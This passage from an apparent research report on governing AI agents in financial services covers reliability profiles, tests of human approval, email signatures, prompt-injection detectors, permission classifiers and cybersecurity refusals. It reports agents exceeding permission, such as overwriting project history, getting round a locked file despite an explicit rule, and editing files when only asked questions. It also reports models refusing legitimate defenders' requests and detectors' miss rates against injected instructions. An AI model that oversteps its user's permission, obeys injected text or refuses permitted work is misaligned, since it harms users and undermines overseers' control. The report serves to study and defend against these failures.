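### The Agent Reliability Profile

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September, propose a standard document for recording both kinds of condition. Several of them work at MLCommons, a non-profit organisation that develops AI benchmarks, and Mike Hsu used to head the US agency that supervises national banks. Each Profile states that one particular deployment of an agent works reliably within an operating boundary. The boundary has four parts, plus an explicit list of what the agent may not do:

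S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

- T is the autonomy tier, from T0 (the agent only reads or suggests) to T4 (it acts without approval at the time, and software blocks anything outside its limits).
- O is the ODD, which covers the use case, data, scope, customer population, jurisdiction and cost of failure.
- A⁺ and A⁻ are the permitted and prohibited classes of action. The draft defines 12 classes, roughly from the harmless to the irreversible, including reading, writing to a customer, moving money and creating further agents.
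- C is the control envelope, the set of safeguards around the agent, such as spending caps and logs.

In one of the draft's examples, an agent sorts alerts about possible money laundering. Its ODD covers retail customers and two patterns of suspicious transactions, and excludes other jurisdictions. The agent may recommend what to do with a case, but no one can close it without an analyst's approval.

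A bank can often establish jurisdiction and customer population from its contracts and records, without the agent inferring them from each message. Hsu and colleagues still expect the agent to notice when a request falls outside its ODD, and then to halt, refuse or escalate. If the agent carries on, the Profile's claim about the ODD fails. The draft therefore keeps runtime detection where it is possible and adds other evidence to it.

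Every important field in a Profile also records where its value came from. The invoice agent's fields might look like this.

| Condition | Evidence | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops at payments above its authority | The firm tried 200 such payments | Measured |
| Payments cannot exceed £2,000 a day | The cap in the runtime's settings | Derived from configuration |
| All suppliers are in the UK | A signed purchasing policy | Taken from a document |
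| Only their owners use staff accounts | The head of IT says so | Attested |
| Suppliers' own email accounts are secure | None | Absent |

A strict envelope would omit the last row. Including it lets an insurer see that the firm depends on its suppliers' email security and has no evidence about it. The Profile also has to show conflicts, such as when a policy gives an agent read-only access but the agent's credentials allow it to write.

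A Profile also has an assurance level for each of the four parts. At level 1 the institution compiles its own documents and settings without running anything, at level 2 it tests the agent itself, and at level 3 an independent assessor runs the tests. The headline level is the lowest of the four:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

The headline level is 1 if an outside assessor has verified the invoice agent's permitted actions and safeguards but the firm has only described its ODD on paper. A supplier therefore cannot use a thorough test of the spending cap to make an untested claim about customers look stronger.

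The draft reports no completed Profiles, so nobody yet knows how often two institutions would describe the same agent the same way. Hsu and colleagues plan to make this comparison one of their first tests.

### Testing whether human approval is real

Many envelopes depend on a person reviewing what the agent proposes. At tier T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined trigger. The software's settings can show that an approval button exists, but not whether the person pressing it reads what is on the screen.

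Hsu and colleagues therefore base the tier partly on the approval log. They look at how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the approval screen shows which account or file the action will affect. If reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the deployment counts as T3 even if its settings require approval for every action.

These figures can be misread. A reviewer who approves a £40 stationery bill in three seconds may have checked everything there was to check, while another may take 20 minutes because a phone call interrupted the review. Few rejections may mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

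Planted errors give better evidence. The firm occasionally inserts a proposal with a material error, such as an invoice with the wrong payee, and blocks it before it can take effect. It then counts how many of them the reviewers catch. This tests the reviewers' judgement, whereas a camera in a car can check only where the driver is looking.

Showing that a reviewer has a low miss rate takes many planted errors. If a reviewer misses each error independently with probability m, the chance of catching all n planted errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. A reviewer who misses 14% of errors has about a 5% chance of catching 20 in a row. To rule out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the firm needs the reviewer to catch 59 planted errors without a miss. At one planted error per working day, the test takes nearly three months, and the reviewer may change jobs or tire of the task in that time.

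The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones. A reviewer who spots wrong account numbers may not notice a convincing invoice for work that nobody did. Hsu and colleagues leave open whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work, and they want employees protected from being punished over the results.

### Identity checks and trusted access

An identity check can support a condition about who is using an agent. Hsu and colleagues describe credentials that let another party verify which AI agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. A bank receiving a payment order could then confirm that a firm's invoice agent sent it and that the firm had authorised the agent to do so. The credential would not show whether the order is correct or whether the agent works reliably, which the Profile is meant to show.

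Checks on human users have a similar limit. In a trusted-access programme, an AI developer verifies a user or an organisation and then allows requests that its models would otherwise refuse or restrict. Such programmes are useful in cybersecurity, because a company's security tester and a criminal may both ask for a program that exploits the same flaw. The tester can show an employer's letter, a passport and a record of earlier work, none of which appears in the request.

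| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | The applicant's name at the time of the check | Who is using the account now |
| Employer's confirmation | The applicant's job | Whether the employer authorised this task |
| Permission from the target's owner | The right to test a named system | Whether the user will stay within it |
| Signed terms of use | What the user promised | What the user intends |

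A check can still reduce misuse by changing who gets access. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who want exploit code mean harm. If verification turns away 90% of them and 20% of honest applicants, about 1 in 8,000 approved users means harm. The developer has reduced the share of harmful users eightfold without learning the purpose of any particular request. But it has also turned away honest users, perhaps including independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them.

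Verification also gives investigators a name. Someone who plans to use an account again has a reason not to abuse it, because the developer can close the account if it discovers abuse. These risks deter a professional tester more than a thief who has bought the tester's password. The accurate entry in the envelope would be "the developer verified the account holder on 3 March", with "the user is a defender" as a separate condition that the check supports only in part.

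### When an attestation stops being true

The head of IT may be right that staff accounts are used only by their owners, but that can change within days. Hsu and colleagues deal with this partly through expiry dates. The Profiles in their examples last for one month or until a material change, whichever comes first. If the head of IT checks the accounts again each month, a lapse that begins at a random moment lasts about 15 days on average before the next check. At 200 requests a day, the agent would handle about 3,000 requests in that time, compared with about 36,500 if the check were yearly. The expiry date doesn't help if the head of IT renews the statement without checking the accounts.

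Each Profile also has an invalidation list of changes that void it or require new tests. Typical entries are a new use case, a more consequential class of action, a change of owner, the removal of an important safeguard, and a new model that may behave differently. In the draft's example of a bank's payment agent, the vendor releases a new model version, and the Profile goes on hold the same day until the bank retests the agent.

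The list works well for changes that software records, such as a new model's version number. It misses a stolen password, because the theft changes no setting in the deployment. It would also miss failures in many of the conditions that most need an attestation.

The strict view's best argument still holds, because an agent cannot fall back if nobody notices that it has left its operating envelope. Gyllenhammar and colleagues accept a residual risk that a vehicle will be outside its ODD despite every precaution, and they want the vehicle to identify this quickly and respond. To check whether their traffic models remain valid, however, they rely on data that engineers collect from the whole fleet over time, and they do not consider real-time checks necessary for this.

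The firm could do something similar by reviewing requests afterwards. A random sample would seldom include a request from a hijacked account, so a better check would be to send every manager a weekly list of the payments requested from their account, through a channel that a thief with the manager's email password cannot reach. If the runtime holds each payment until the manager has responded to the list, rather than for a fixed seven days, it only needs to check whether the manager has confirmed the payment. Managers may still approve the list without reading it.

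Attested conditions also face the strict view's complaint that a developer can blame any loss on somebody else's dishonesty. Driver assistance rules have a version of this problem. The driver remains responsible, yet UNECE admits that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers understand the manufacturer's instructions. Warg describes a related hazard, the "unfair transition", in which a person or system must take control without being ready and able to.

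A Profile requires a named owner and a signature, which make it harder to pass the blame to an unnamed user. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have an incentive to describe their agents favourably, and they propose treating claims without evidence as if no Profile existed. The choice of owner also matters. The head of IT can require hardware keys and investigate a suspicious sign-in, so it is reasonable to ask them to vouch for staff accounts. A supplier who has never heard of the agent can do neither. If the firm's envelope depends on that supplier's email security, the firm has to obtain the evidence itself or limit what an email from the supplier can make the agent do.

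## How far the reliability of a content source can be observed

The firm cannot inspect its suppliers' email systems, yet its invoice agent has to decide which of their messages to act on. "Reliable" has too many meanings to serve as a condition in the envelope, and four narrower questions are easier to work with:

- Who produced the content?
- Has anyone altered it since?
- Is it true?
- Does it carry instructions aimed at the agent?

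The runtime can often determine who produced a message and whether anyone altered it, because cryptographic checks give a definite answer. It has to infer from the wording whether a text contains instructions for the agent. Truth is the hardest of these four attributes to observe, because a false account number looks just like a correct one.

Suppose an invoice for £4,800 arrives from the haulier's usual address with a new account number. The delivery was real and the amount is right, but a thief has taken over the haulier's mailbox and owns the new account.

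### What domain names and signatures establish

A domain name is the part of a web or email address that an organisation registers, such as haulier.example. It identifies whoever controls the name, but anyone can register a similar one. Software that compares a sender's domain with the supplier list character by character will flag haulier-payments.example, but a language model may accept it because it looks plausible.

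A web domain also limits who can publish under it. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which tests agents with planted pages, assumes that the attacker does not control government sites, university sites or Wikipedia. A firm that lets its agent read only approved domains makes a similar assumption, which fails if someone breaks into one of those domains.

The visible sender of an email is only text that the sending software fills in. Three standards let the receiving server check it:

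- SPF: the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM: the sending server signs the message, and the receiver checks the signature against a key that the domain's owner publishes. Changing the signed text breaks the signature.
- DMARC: the domain that passed SPF or DKIM has to match the one in the visible sender address, and the owner states what receivers should do with mail that fails.

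The receiving mail server records the results of SPF and DKIM checks, so the runtime can read whether a message passed or failed. Legitimate mail sometimes fails, because forwarding can break SPF and a mailing list that adds a footer can break DKIM. A pass verifies only the domain, so if a thief logs in with a haulier's password, the haulier's server still signs the message as usual.

Files can carry signatures too. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a standard for Content Credentials, which C2PA (2025) describes as records of provenance bound cryptographically to an image, recording or document. A credential contains statements about where and when someone made the file, what they changed and whether they used AI. Software can check that the credential is well-formed, that nobody has tampered with it and that the signer is on a known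 trust list. C2PA stresses in its explainer that these checks don't establish that the statements are true, and its technical specification, *Content Credentials*, makes not judging their truth a guiding principle.

The record may also have gaps, because someone can edit a file without updating its credential and a later signer can then add a new one. Trust in the file depends on that latest signer. The check shows that nobody has altered the file since the last signature, but does not establish what happened to it before then.

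Suppose the haulier's accounts software signs every invoice, and the thief uses that software.

| Question | What the runtime finds | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Who produced it? | The haulier's domain and signing key | A thief using the haulier's systems |
| Has anyone altered it? | Not since the signature | The same |
| Is it true? | A real delivery and a new account number | The account is the thief's |
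| Does it carry instructions aimed at the agent? | None | The same |

The signature is technically correct. It is calculated from the file and a secret key, and the calculation works equally well whether the account number is true or false. The signature still lets the firm rule out an outsider with a lookalike address and identify which company to phone. An auditor can also repeat the check on the file later, so others can verify the signer's identity, though not the sender's honesty.

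### How well models judge conflicting sources

A language model can look for signs that a text is wrong. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this on four invented webs with 15,476 articles on 77 sites. The 587 questions were about fictitious people and events, so a model could not answer from memory. Agents could search and read without limit. In half the runs, an extra article with plausible but false claims appeared at the top of the first search's results.

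| | Correct without the planted article | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People (small sample) | 98% | 93% |

The agents had enough evidence to reject the false claims. Several independent articles supported each true answer, while the planted claims typically appeared in one article and cited studies that no other source mentioned. But GPT-5 made only slightly more tool calls when the false article was present (6.61 on average, against 6.45), and the models' confidence in their wrong answers stayed high.

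The models in this test are no longer the best available, and their prompt did not tell them to cross-check. Shah and Ozgur suspect that the agents trusted whatever came first, but the article appeared only at the top, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its rank from that of its persuasive text.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, looked more closely at which cues models follow. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some trials, one source backed its figure with impossible statistics. For example, an analyst reports that a company kept 75% of its customers, based on a sample of 2,400, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. The usual margin of error for such a sample is

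1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points either way, so the interval should be nearly 60 times as wide.

When the models reviewed this claim alone, each identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. In the group chat they mostly ignored it. Pradhan and Goley measured how far a dissenting source pulled the model's estimate away from the others:

weight = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's figure − average of the others)

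If the other sources average 82%, a dissenter gives 49% and the model answers 55%, the answer has moved 27 of the 33 points toward the dissenter, a weight of 0.82. Opus 4.5 gave a lone dissenter an average weight of 0.68 when the statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. GPT-5.4 gave weights of 0.58 and 0.48. A sensible description of the method raised a source's influence, while jargon from the wrong field added almost nothing. The models therefore responded to whether the text read like competent analysis and seldom checked whether the numbers fitted the method.

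A checklist naming the exact errors to look for helped some models, but two others came to trust impossible statistics more. The checklist cut the weight GPT-5.4 gave to impossible statistics by 0.22 and to valid ones by only 0.04, so Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompting produces blanket scepticism seems too strong for that model. A firm could write such a checklist only if it knew the forger's mistake in advance.

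The runtime could instead send each source to a model separately, since the models spotted this flaw when given the claim alone. But in that setting all six also criticised every valid claim, so a monitor that treated any criticism as a warning would flag everything. The models also missed other errors in isolation, and none of the six identified an impossibly small p-value in the marketing scenario more than 23% of the time.

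Asking a model for a general trust rating of its sources appears to add little. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), gpt-oss-20b rated the trustworthiness of its retrieved documents before revising its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

Everyday results look better, because most searches contain no planted page. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that four assistants mostly cited highly credible sources. Perplexity performed best, with only 0.7% of its cited sources rated non-credible. The search engine may partly explain these results. In the simulations of *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), a standard keyword-based ranking had 19% exposure to adversarial content, while rankings by a language model had less exposure but required much more computation.

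A runtime can also look up a site's reputation on a list that fact-checkers maintain. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) distinguishes this reputed credibility, which comes from third-party reports, from presumed credibility, which comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, such as newspapers. The runtime can read either from a table. Both describe how reliable a source usually is, so neither would have shown that the haulier, which had an excellent record, became unreliable when the thief got in.

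### Detecting instructions aimed at the agent

Developers often place a detector between the tools and the agent, usually a small classifier that scores each incoming text and blocks those that look like prompt injections. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 detectors on three datasets: AgentDojo, τ-bench (simulated customer service for a retailer and an airline) and BIPIA (emails, tables and code answers with inserted instructions). The table gives results for four of the detectors. To measure miss rates, Liu set each detector's threshold separately for each dataset, so that it falsely flagged 1% of the harmless texts.

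| Detector | False alarms on AgentDojo, default threshold | Misses, AgentDojo | Misses, τ-bench | Misses, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 97.9% | 47.3% | 4.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 27.8% | 84.8% | 96.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 30.6% | 42.1% | 89.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 17.8% | 0.0% | 62.3% |

A firm that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would pick PIGuard, which misses nearly every attack in AgentDojo. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA texts. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, although its training data did not include their attacks, because that data had the same form as the text that agents receive. These detectors seem better at recognising familiar kinds of input than hostile instructions in general.

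False alarms also accumulate over a task. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged harmless outputs such as a message confirming a new password, and it would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks when no attack was under way. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), published in the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Access*, warns that the single score most tests report hides this problem.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, used more realistic attacks. They collected injections that a deployed browser agent had met on live websites, and paired each attacked page with a clean copy of the same page. Half the test pages were therefore clean, and the miss rate follows from the published accuracy and false alarm rate:

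miss rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy) − false alarm rate

On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra was 91.1% accurate and raised false alarms on 14.3% of clean pages, so it missed about 3.5% of attacks. Claude Opus 5.5 raised false alarms on only 4.0% of clean pages but missed about 20% of attacks. If false alarms were independent, an agent that read five clean pages would be stopped 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra as its detector and 19% of the time with Opus 5.5.

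A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on other pairs from the same collection missed about 2% of attacks and flagged 1.35% of clean HTML pages. Liu's results suggest treating these rates with caution, since the test pages closely resembled the training pages. The collection may also make all the detectors look more accurate than they are. Chen and colleagues kept a live page only if at least four of six votes, two from each of three language models, identified an injection, so the test probably lacks attacks that such models tend to overlook.

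A model can recognise an attack and still obey it. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction during a task, the same model flagged the page containing it when asked only to classify the page. The check therefore has to run separately from the task and be able to withhold the text from the agent.

When attackers adapt to a detector, it misses more of their attacks, often many more, so detection rates measured on fixed attacks are best-case figures.

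Laboratories usually publish how often attacks succeed, which depends on the model as well as the detector. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results with and without "probes" that inspect tool results for injected instructions. In coding tasks, the probes cut the success rate of one automated attacker from 9.26% to 2.05%, and that of a stronger one from 56.87% to 12.80%. Between a fifth and a quarter of the successes remained in both cases, but for Claude Sonnet 5 with extended thinking, about four fifths remained under the stronger attacker. The probes' benefit therefore varies a good deal between models.

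The figures for Fable 5.1 mostly describe an older model. The successful attacks were against Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a separate cybersecurity classifier intervenes. Anthropic does not report a false alarm rate for the probes alongside these results, so a firm cannot tell how much legitimate work the probes would interrupt.

OpenAI's figures also mix the two. In its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content succeeded, compared with about 0.05% of those typed directly into the chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust.

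*WAInjectBench* (2025), a test of detectors for web agents, found that they generally catch attacks with explicit instructions but that results vary widely for other kinds. A thief's invoice that is ordinary except for a wrong account number gives them even less to find. Even a perfect detector of injected instructions would pass it, because it contains no instruction to the agent.

### Conditions, estimates and phone calls

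Under the strict view, an envelope can use authentication and matching. The firm's envelope might require that a supplier's message pass DMARC for a domain on the approved list and that the account number match the firm's own records. The runtime can check both before it pays. The thief's invoice passes the domain check but fails the account check, and neither check reveals anything about the thief.

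A valid signature should not change how the agent treats the text. In a system such as FIDES or CaMeL, a signed supplier email still needs the label "untrusted", because an attacker with access to the supplier's mailbox can sign hostile instructions.

The envelope should include the output of a hostile-instruction detector only as an estimate, along with the detector's false alarm and miss rates. The false alarm rate is easier to establish, because the firm can run the detector over its own past mail, nearly all of which is harmless, and count the jobs it would have stopped. In Liu's tests, detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other, but their ranking by attacks caught on one poorly predicted their ranking on the other. The firm should therefore put less confidence in the stated miss rate and keep its spending caps.

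Estimates of a web page's credibility have less support. No error rate from these experiments would transfer to an agent that reads different pages with a different model. A readable rule, such as requiring the same answer from three domains before the agent acts on it, can provide partial protection. This rule would probably have blocked most of Shah and Ozgur's planted claims, which typically had a single source. But the runtime cannot easily determine whether the domains it counts are independent, because a forger can register three domains and honest sites copy one another's mistakes.

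Confirming that the haulier really changed banks requires a check outside the agent. A member of staff can phone the haulier on a number the firm held before the email arrived, and record the answer where the runtime can read it. The number of calls depends on how often suppliers change accounts, not on how many invoices they send. With 300 suppliers who each change banks once in ten years, the firm would make about 30 calls a year. The call is reliable only if the number is genuine, so the firm has to treat an email announcing a new phone number with the same suspicion as one announcing a new account.

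## How far a user's intent can be observed

Phoning the haulier can establish whose bank account the invoice names, but it does not help the agent understand what the firm's own staff intend. Suppose the finance manager writes, "Please clear the haulier's old invoices." "Clear" could mean pay, archive or delete, and "old" could mean last month's or last year's. Even if the agent picks the right reading, the manager may have an unstated motive, such as hiding payments to a relative's company.

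A user's "intent" can mean the instruction, which is what the user wants done, including limits the user takes for granted, or the purpose, which is what the user wants it for. The clarity of an instruction doesn't show whether its purpose is honest, since an embezzler can give a clear instruction and an honest manager a vague one. Most evidence about the instruction is in the conversation, and the user has good reason to supply more. But users have good reason to hide a harmful purpose, and most evidence of one is outside the conversation.

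### Judging whether the user authorised an action

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode, introduced in March 2026, in which a second language model, acting as a classifier, makes most of these decisions. Actions that only read files go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the project folder, because users can review them later. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

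The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of branches (parallel versions of the code), and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

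The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went further than its user wanted.

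| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out cases where an agent overstepped and nobody noticed.

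In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent overwrote the project's history. The danger was visible in the command, but the user had not said how far the permission went. The classifier missed fewer dangerous actions when Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's words therefore mainly give the classifier grounds to allow an action, and it sometimes infers more permission from them than the user gave.

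*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the limits of the permission unclear. Overall, 81% of the excessive actions got through. More than a third of the 253 actions in the test never reached the classifier, because the agent made the change by editing a project file. Of the 160 that did reach it, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive actions and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. These two error rates add up to 102%, which is no better than the 100% expected from guessing.

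This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, since the two tests used very different cases. The classifier seems to do well when the user's words make their intent clear, and no better than chance when they don't. Later improvements are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and that it missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic did this mostly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. Those facts make an action's effects easier to judge but don't show what the user meant.

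### Instructions that leave something out

Ji and several of the same co-authors also studied the agents themselves in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They took 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting stale branches, and wrote 32 versions of the request for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target, and whether a mistake would reach a shared or live system. Five agent-model pairings, most using small models, then worked through the requests with permission prompts switched off.

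Agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. How clearly the request identified the target mattered most. Agents did the job and nothing else in 67.9% of these runs when the target was uniquely identified, but in only 8.6% when the reference was as vague as "the old one". Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering the share from 50.9% to 29.4%. The stakes hardly affected whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of low-stakes runs and 64.0% of high-stakes ones. Based on these results, when a haulier has three open invoices, "deal with invoice 2217" is a safer message to the invoice agent than "pay the haulier's invoice".

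Users also leave out restrictions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed different kinds of information from 48 tasks and ran them on 20 combinations of model and runtime, for a total of 20,160 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs for the complete request and for three of the six altered versions.

| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Kept to the user's restrictions | Did both |
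|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| The goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| The restrictions | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Users usually find out when a request leaves out a goal, because the work stops, but they may not notice a missing restriction, because the job gets finished and looks fine. In the last row, Huang and colleagues scored the agents against rules that the request no longer contained, so the result doesn't show disobedience. A user with no such rule in mind could have sent the same request.

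Writing a user's intent down as an explicit rule prevents most violations of it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions and had a language model continue each one in the role of the user. In one scenario, the agent needed to change a locked file. The three agents tested got round the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, often treating it as a fault to repair. Lim and Neo then added an explicit rule against changing locked files or their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got round the lock, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and concluded it would have to "work around it". A firm that cares about the lock can enforce it in the runtime instead of relying on a written rule.

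In another scenario, the user only asked questions. GPT-5.6 Terra edited files anyway in 6 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. When one user asked why the agent had chosen a fallback, Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism and changed three files. This behaviour isn't absurd, because people often phrase requests as questions, such as "Can you pay this today?"

A human reviewer checked ten of these verdicts and disagreed with three, all cases in which the agent had changed only comments or documentation. Lim and Neo attribute the disagreement to a misreading of their scoring rules, which count any edit. But many users might agree with the reviewer, so a firm that lists "within the user's instruction" as an attribute has to specify which edits count.

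### When agents ask

An agent that isn't sure what the user wants can ask. In the operations tasks, Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but not consistently more often as the action did. Claude Code running the small model Haiku 4.5 asked in 30% of runs when the action was clear, 63% at the third of four levels of vagueness, and 50% at the last. Their explanation is that a missing target gives the agent an answerable question, such as which of three branches the user means, whereas a vague wish gives it nothing definite to ask about. High stakes prompted few extra questions, since a dangerous task doesn't necessarily lack information the user could supply.

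How often a model asks also depends on the runtime. One small OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software and in 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool.

Asking the user questions helps least when the request leaves out restrictions. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of their agents' questions by replacing each run that included a question with the same system's results on the complete request. When the goal was missing, the share of finished tasks would rise from 13.8% to 38.0%. When restrictions were missing, the share of runs that kept to them would rise only from 4.7% to 9.4%. Agents seldom ask about a rule they don't know exists. The estimate assumes that the user's reply supplies everything that was missing, which real users may not do.

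Telling a model to ask when in doubt doesn't work well either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such prompts either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to help. They trained a model with a reward for useful questions, based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

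If the reply raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.75, the gain is ln 3, or about 1.1. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged earns 0. A second reward teaches the model to ask only when the query is ambiguous. The resulting model, though smaller, beat the strongest rival method on three question-answering tests. *LHAW* (2026) similarly measures the improvement in performance per question asked on long tasks.

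Both methods require the right answer in advance. A firm seldom knows it for live requests, but it can write some rules, checkable at runtime, for when the agent must ask the user to clarify. For example, if more than one open invoice matches a request, the agent has to ask which one the user means.

### Requests that a defender and an intruder would word alike

Clarifying questions depend on a user who wants the agent to understand. A user with a harmful purpose may give a complete and unambiguous instruction. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for the OWASP Top 10, a published list of common security weaknesses. The request could come from a company engineer who wants to fix the weaknesses or from an intruder who has stolen the code and wants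 to exploit them. Dual-use requests like this one are routine in cybersecurity.

Linder and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably deduce a user's purpose from the request alone, and that a stated purpose is a poor substitute. When they wrote two requests for identical actions with different opening words, three leading models refused one and carried out the other. They propose that experts instead rate a request's content by how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm the attack could do, how much skill it takes, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often honest users ask for it.

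The last rating brings back some evidence about purpose. In one example, a user asks the agent to search a company's cloud storage for files with "password" in their names, download them and erase the day's access logs. Honest administrators rarely need to do all of that, so the request is suspicious whatever reason the user gives. Rarity is weak evidence, though, because many legitimate jobs are also rare. The experts also found this rating highly subjective, since each of them relied on their experience at the places they had worked.

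Models trained to refuse harmful requests have tended to react to how a request sounds. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so every refusal was a false alarm. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 43.8% of those asking for help hardening a system. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

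The models refused 21.8% of the students' requests that claimed authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers reworded the refused requests to leave out the claim, the refusal rate for all requests that had made the claim fell to 13.7%. A claim of authorisation is evidence of honesty only if honest users make it more often than dishonest ones. Campbell and colleagues' rates imply that about 6% of the students' requests contained such a claim. If 20% of intruders' requests did, the claim would multiply the odds that a request came from an intruder by 0.20 / 0.06, or about 3.3. Nobody knows the real figure for intruders, and they can change it at any time.

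A fairer test of models' judgement keeps the task fixed and varies only the purpose. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. A model that answers 90% of each version safely could be safe on all three versions in anywhere from 70% to 90% of the sets, depending on how much its failures overlap. The share of sets in which all three answers were safe was consistently lower than the average share of single answers that were safe. Rewording an ambiguous request without changing its meaning could also change a model's answer from safe to unsafe.

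Uppaal and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and gave unsafe answers 0. The best model averaged 0.56 and all the models together averaged 0.42, though the malicious requests lower these averages because they allow little safe help. Answers that stayed general but kept to the risky topic were often unsafe, which is a problem for safe-completion training. Models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and answered that. These results probably still overstate how well the models perform, because a competent criminal would send the benign version of a request instead of the malicious version, which makes the purpose obvious.

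Developers of newer models still have to trade missed malicious requests against refusals of legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 handed over to an older model on about 8% of the tasks in one independent index, mostly science questions, and another tester met refusals on nearly all of its biology and cybersecurity questions. These refusals and handovers were false alarms as judgements of intent, because the people asking were evaluators rather than attackers.

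### Evidence from a whole session or account

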